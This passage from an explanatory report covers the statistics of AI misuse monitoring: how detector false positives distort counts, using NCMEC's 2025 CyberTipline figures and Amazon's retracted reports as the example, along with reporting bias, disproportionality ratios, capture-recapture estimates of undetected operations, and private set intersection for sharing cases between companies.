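If the companies counted every flagged request as misuse in their published figures, A's rate would be nearly six times B's. The small difference in specificity has such a large effect because innocent requests outnumber misuse by 999 to 1.

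Having people check the flags removes the false alarms, but it can also reverse the ranking. Before any checks, Company A looked almost six times worse than Company B. If each company has time to check 1,000 flags chosen at random, A will confirm about 83 cases and B about 474, which makes A look almost six times better.

The solution is to publish the number of flags as well as the number checked and confirmed. A's reviewers confirmed 8.3% of their sample, and 8.3% of 10,890 is about 900. B's confirmed 47.4%, and 47.4% of 1,899 is also about 900, so the two companies' totals match, as they should.

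This correction doesn't help with misuse that the detector missed. A's 100 missed cases are among about 989,000 requests that its detector did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of those requests would contain one missed case on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. Reviewers would read thousands of innocent people's conversations and learn very little about the missed misuse.

It would take less work to run old cases and staff-written imitations through the detector and count how many it catches. This probably overestimates sensitivity, because the test won't include criminals' newest tricks. Complaints from outside can also reveal misuse that the detector missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, so the share for misuse could be quite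 different, but a company that relied only on its detector could not calculate it.

Analysts can also rearrange the formula to estimate the misuse rate directly:

misuse rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This works only if the organisations know their specificity extremely well. If A's true misuse rate was 0.1% and its specificity was 99%, it would estimate a rate of 0.16% if it believed its specificity was 99.05%, and 0.04% if it believed 98.95%. For rare kinds of misuse, checking a sample of the flags is much safer.

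### A million false alarms in the US figures

Detector error has already distorted a national statistic. US law requires companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the US non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, 1.5 million of them linked to generative AI. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of the AI-linked reports.

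Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible matches with known abuse material, which it found by scanning public web data that it planned to use for training its models. Its staff later checked the matches and confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671 (99.60% of the total) were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that it had since added filters that substantially reduce such errors.

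Amazon had scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least 2 billion, the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one item in 1,800, so its specificity was above 99.9%, which is high by ordinary standards. Nearly all its flags were still wrong, because real matches were so rare. Amazon had also deliberately set a low threshold for a match. That is sensible for cleaning training data, where losing a harmless picture matters little, but it makes the flags useless as a count of abuse.

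Even the correct matches were not evidence of AI misuse. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked the same box for AI-made pictures, text prompts asking for such pictures, abuse images that users uploaded with a prompt, and old images found in training data.

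In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them (78%), and OpenAI was second with about 75,000. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The misunderstanding of Amazon's figures lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg reported what they meant.

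NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a 2025 total of more than 400,000 AI-related reports, roughly the old total minus the reports Amazon retracted.

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
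| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, for example through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | More than 200,000 |

About half of the reports therefore don't show what anyone did with AI. An earlier version of NCMEC's page put that last group at more than 133,000, so the revision changed more than Amazon's share.

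It is hard to tell how much AI-related abuse has actually grown. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety institute, calculated that reports had risen more than 8,400% from 4,700 in 2023, but cautioned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. The 2024 total may have the same problem as the first 2025 total, since Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024.

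Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That conclusion now looks too confident, because NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. But NCMEC's page gives only totals for earlier years, so there is no equivalent figure to compare this one with.

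Companies also recognise fewer files as AI-generated than NCMEC does. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 of the files they sent as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Testing agreement between coders, with a measure such as kappa, would have revealed this gap early.

Reports do not correspond one-to-one with offenders or images. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, fewer than half were unique.

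The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, counts the AI-generated child sexual abuse images it identifies. It found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512 (Pandey, 2026). These counts are better evidence of growth than a checkbox because the foundation itself identified the images as AI-generated, but they still depend on how hard its staff searched and where they looked.

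### Counts that follow the reporters

Reporting bias occurs when reported cases differ systematically from all cases. New laws can cause it. Reports to the CyberTipline of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and reports of people enticing children online rose by 158%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to a 2024 law that obliged companies to report these crimes. The crimes may also have become more common, but the totals can't show by how much.

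Recorded incidents can also rise because more organisations report them. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Jerry Gamblin argued that the list of software flaws is growing partly because more organisations now find and record them. The totals from a misuse scheme would look alarming for the first few years for the same reason. Suppose five companies record 300 incidents one year, and eight companies record 480 the next. The total has risen by 60%, but if the original five recorded only 290 of the 480, their own total has fallen by about 3%. Analysts should publish both the change in the overall total and the change among companies that reported in both years.

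Public collections also depend on what someone chose to publish. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a website that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The site states that it counts published reports, which "is not the same as what happened".

It also grades the evidence for each attack. In 146 "confirmed" cases, someone with direct knowledge, such as the AI company or the victim, says that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as coding style. The remaining 33 are "suspected". Readers who distrust inference can count only the confirmed cases.

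Grades can't correct for attacks that nobody wrote about. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Each of those 201 could have been missing from the record if its only publisher had decided not to report it. A single announcement can also add several attacks at once. The site's five entries for February 2024, almost a fifth of that year's total, cover state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed together.

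Ranking AI companies with this list would be a mistake, especially because nobody has named the model in 170 of the 289 cases.

The share of the site's cases in which AI carried out some of the attack itself, with or without close direction, rose from 16% in 2025 (13 of 80) to 45% in 2026 (79 of 177). More reporting alone would not explain this rise, because the percentage would have stayed the same if publishers had written about twice as many attacks of every kind. However, they may have become more interested in writing about autonomous attacks.

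Anthropic says the cases it publishes are not typical, and its study of 832 banned accounts is not a random sample either. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators' work, and included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The finding that most of these accounts were used to make offensive tools therefore describes people whom Anthropic noticed, banned and could study closely. Someone who asked a few vague questions before a break-in would be less likely to appear in the study.

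### What pooled breach data can show

Security specialists have long combined cases from many organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses anonymised data from almost 100 contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon converts all the data to VERIS, its shared vocabulary. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data.

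Using many kinds of contributor reduces the effect of any one firm's blind spots, but it doesn't produce a random sample, because forensics firms see victims who hire them and insurers see insured victims. Verizon warns that differences between industries may reflect reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size, as its figures for three industries illustrate.

| Industry | Incidents | Confirmed breaches | Breaches as a share of incidents |
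|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 34% |
| Education | 1,302 | 1,252 | 96% |
| Healthcare | 1,492 | 1,438 | 96% |

Finance and education have nearly the same number of breaches, but finance has almost three times as many incidents. The counts fit two explanations. Banks may suffer more attacks that expose no data, such as floods of traffic that block a website, or schools and hospitals may report attacks mainly when data leaks.

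Verizon's report is more useful for comparing shares within its data, such as the share of breaches that began with phishing. But a falling share doesn't always mean fewer incidents. Miscellaneous errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 8% in the 2026 edition, while "system intrusion" rose from 36% to 61%. People may have made just as many errors as before while contributors submitted more intrusions.

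Changes to categories also affect the share of incidents in each one. Stolen credentials were the way in for only 13% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition and were no longer the most common route. According to Security Point Break (2026), Verizon attributed some of the decline to a new method that counts pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) separately. A comparability ratio would show how much of the decline came from the new method.

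The report's charts show 95% confidence ranges, and a misuse scheme should do the same. Readers would need a warning that these ranges account only for random variation. If victims in an industry don't report incidents, that industry's figure will be wrong however narrow its range is.

### Finding unusual patterns without a denominator

Drug-safety analysts often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. This method, called disproportionality analysis, also works for misuse if an AI product replaces the drug and a category of misuse replaces the reaction.

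| | Fraud | Other misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | *a* = 60 | *b* = 40 | 100 |
| All other companies | *c* = 140 | *d* = 260 | 400 |

Two measures are common. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.60 / 0.35 ≈ 1.7

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (60 / 40) / (140 / 260) ≈ 2.8

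Fraud's share of incidents is 1.7 times as large at company A as elsewhere, which is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is higher because fraud is common in these data. For a rare category, the two measures would be almost equal. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.4 to 2.1 for the PRR and 1.8 to 4.4 for the ROR, so the difference between company A and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

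These ratios are useful because a company's overall effort cancels out. If A's investigators had found half as much misuse of every kind, *a* and *b* would be 30 and 20, and neither ratio would change.

Fraud makes up an unusually large share of company A's incidents, but that doesn't show that fraud is more frequent there. If A has 100 million users and 0.6 frauds per million, while the other companies have 200 million users between them and 0.7 frauds per million, A's customers commit slightly less fraud per user than the other companies' customers.

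A change in the number of cases recorded in one category also changes the ratios for the others. Suppose A installs a better detector for hacking and records 100 more cases. Its 60 fraud cases now make up 30% of its 200 incidents, so the PRR for fraud drops from 1.7 to about 0.86 and there is no longer a warning about fraud, even though the fraud itself hasn't changed.

A high ratio should lead someone to read the cases, but it should never be treated as a verdict. Company A's chatbot may be unusually good at writing affectionate letters, or A may have just hired three fraud investigators. Chance alone will also make some ratios look high. Ten companies and seven kinds of activity give 70 ratios, of which three or four would look unusual at the usual 5% significance level.

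### Estimating how many operations nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many misuse operations have escaped notice.

Suppose company A finds 120 operations, company B finds 80, and 24 of these are the same. B found 24 of A's 120, or 20%. If B finds 20% of all operations, its 80 must be 20% of the total, which is therefore 400:

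estimated total = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

Together the companies found 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different operations out of an estimated 400, so about 224 remain undiscovered. The estimated total is rough, and a standard correction for small samples lowers it to 391, with a 95% confidence interval of about 280 to 500.

The interval accounts for chance but not for violations of the method's assumptions. The most important assumption is that each company finds operations independently of the other. Suppose A sends B tips that lead it to 20 more operations that A has already found. B's count rises to 100 and the overlap to 44, so the estimate falls by about a third, to (120 × 100) / 44, or about 273, even though the actual number of operations hasn't changed.

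A and B can correct for this by recording how each operation was discovered and leaving those 20 out of both B's list and the overlap. When a tip arrives, B could also check whether its own detector had already flagged the accounts. In principle, the companies could hold back a few tips at random to keep their findings independent, but criminals would keep robbing people in the meantime. Tips from outside cause the same problem. If a dating site alerts both companies to the same group, that one message puts the group on both lists.

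Violating other assumptions pushes the estimate upward. The method assumes that either company could have found any of the operations, but some criminals use only one product. Suppose there are 300 operations, of which 100 use only A, 100 only B and 100 both. If each company finds half of the operations on its own service, each finds 100, with about 25 in common, and the formula gives 400 instead of 300. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If A and B had recognised only 16 of their 24 common operations in the first example, the estimate would have been 600.

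Both companies are more likely to find large, careless operations, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out groups that use only open-weight models on their own computers, because neither company can detect them.

Applying the method to *AI Hacking Incidents* would produce a number that looks far more precise than it is, because publishers favour dramatic stories and the site doesn't offer two separate, complete lists. Still, the low overlap between publishers suggests that many attacks go unreported, since about a fifth of the attacks have more than one independent publisher.

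A third list, for example from banks, would improve the estimates. Analysts could then test whether two of the lists overlapped more than expected and adjust for it. They should still publish a range showing the results under several assumptions. A government budgeting for fraud investigators could plan more safely with a range of 270 to 600 than with a single estimate of 400.

### Matching cases without exchanging files

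Capture-recapture requires companies to know which cases they have in common, but exchanging lists of suspects to find out is intrusive. They could instead compare hashes, the digital fingerprints that technology companies already use for terrorist material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes of abuse images and videos with 78 companies. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash.

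Ordinary hashes protect pictures better than phone numbers. There are too many possible pictures for anyone to recover one by guessing, but there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a company that received hashed phone numbers could hash every possible number and look for matches.

A cryptographic method called private set intersection avoids this. One version works as follows:

1. Companies A and B write their phone numbers or payment details in the same format.
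2. Each company scrambles its list with a secret key and sends the result to the other.
3. Each company scrambles the list it has received a second time, with its own key, and returns it.
4. The two scramblings give the same result in either order, so a number on both lists ends up as the same code. The companies compare the codes.

Neither company can read entries that appear only on the other's list. If each one shuffles the list before returning it, they learn only how many entries match. If they keep the order, each also learns which of its own entries match, and investigators would need that information.

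In the invented fraud, companies A and B might discover that an account in record M-0417 and one in M-0431 used the same payment details. They could then exchange the record numbers and let investigators decide whether one group controlled both sets of accounts. A person has to make that decision because the number of matching details does not show how many operations the companies have in common. One group that reused ten phone numbers could produce ten matches.

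The method has weaknesses that cryptography can't fix. Company B could add an ordinary customer's phone number to its list to find out whether Company A had banned that person. An independent body, such as the non-profit that maintains the scheme, could prevent this by checking that every entry came from a recorded case. Innocent people can also match by accident if they have used the same internet address, for example at a hotel, so companies should require at least two matching details. Fraudsters who buy new phones and open new bank accounts won't match.

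Companies can match pictures using hashes that tolerate cropping or small edits. Looser matching produces more false alarms, as Amazon discovered.

### The least that companies would need to share

Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap, and propose a template for reporting individual incidents. Comparing companies also requires facts about each company as a whole, and five kinds would be enough for the calculations above. The entries for company A are invented.

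| Information | What company A might enter | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by category, with the version of the scheme | 120 operations under version 2, of which 70 were "deceive people for gain" | Adding up totals, calculating disproportionality and adjusting for changed categories |
| Units of use | 100 million accounts and 1 billion requests | Calculating rates |
| Detection method | Detector first noticed 90 operations, victims and banks 30; estimated sensitivity 90% | Judging what the company probably missed |
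| Review effort | 10.9 million flags, of which staff checked 1,000 at random and confirmed 83 | Correcting for false alarms |
| Overlap | 24 operations in common with company B, none through tips from B | Removing duplicates and estimating the undiscovered total |

The counts need one agreed unit, which here is the operation. The fourth row counts flagged requests rather than operations, so it can't be added to the first row. A company should also report any change of detector or threshold during the year. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of that change for a rise in fraud.

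Some of the figures that companies report would help criminals if published. A fraudster who knew that company A caught 90% of scams and company B caught 45% would choose B. The scheme's managers could receive the exact figures in confidence and publish only adjusted rates with ranges. They could also combine very small counts, since a lone entry for weapons work might reveal an ongoing investigation.

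Companies might not agree to share all five at first. After the counts, review effort seems the most valuable, because it takes only a few numbers to report and prevents the worst mistakes. If each of Amazon's million reports had carried a note that nobody had checked the match, journalists and senators would have had good reason not to count each report as a case.
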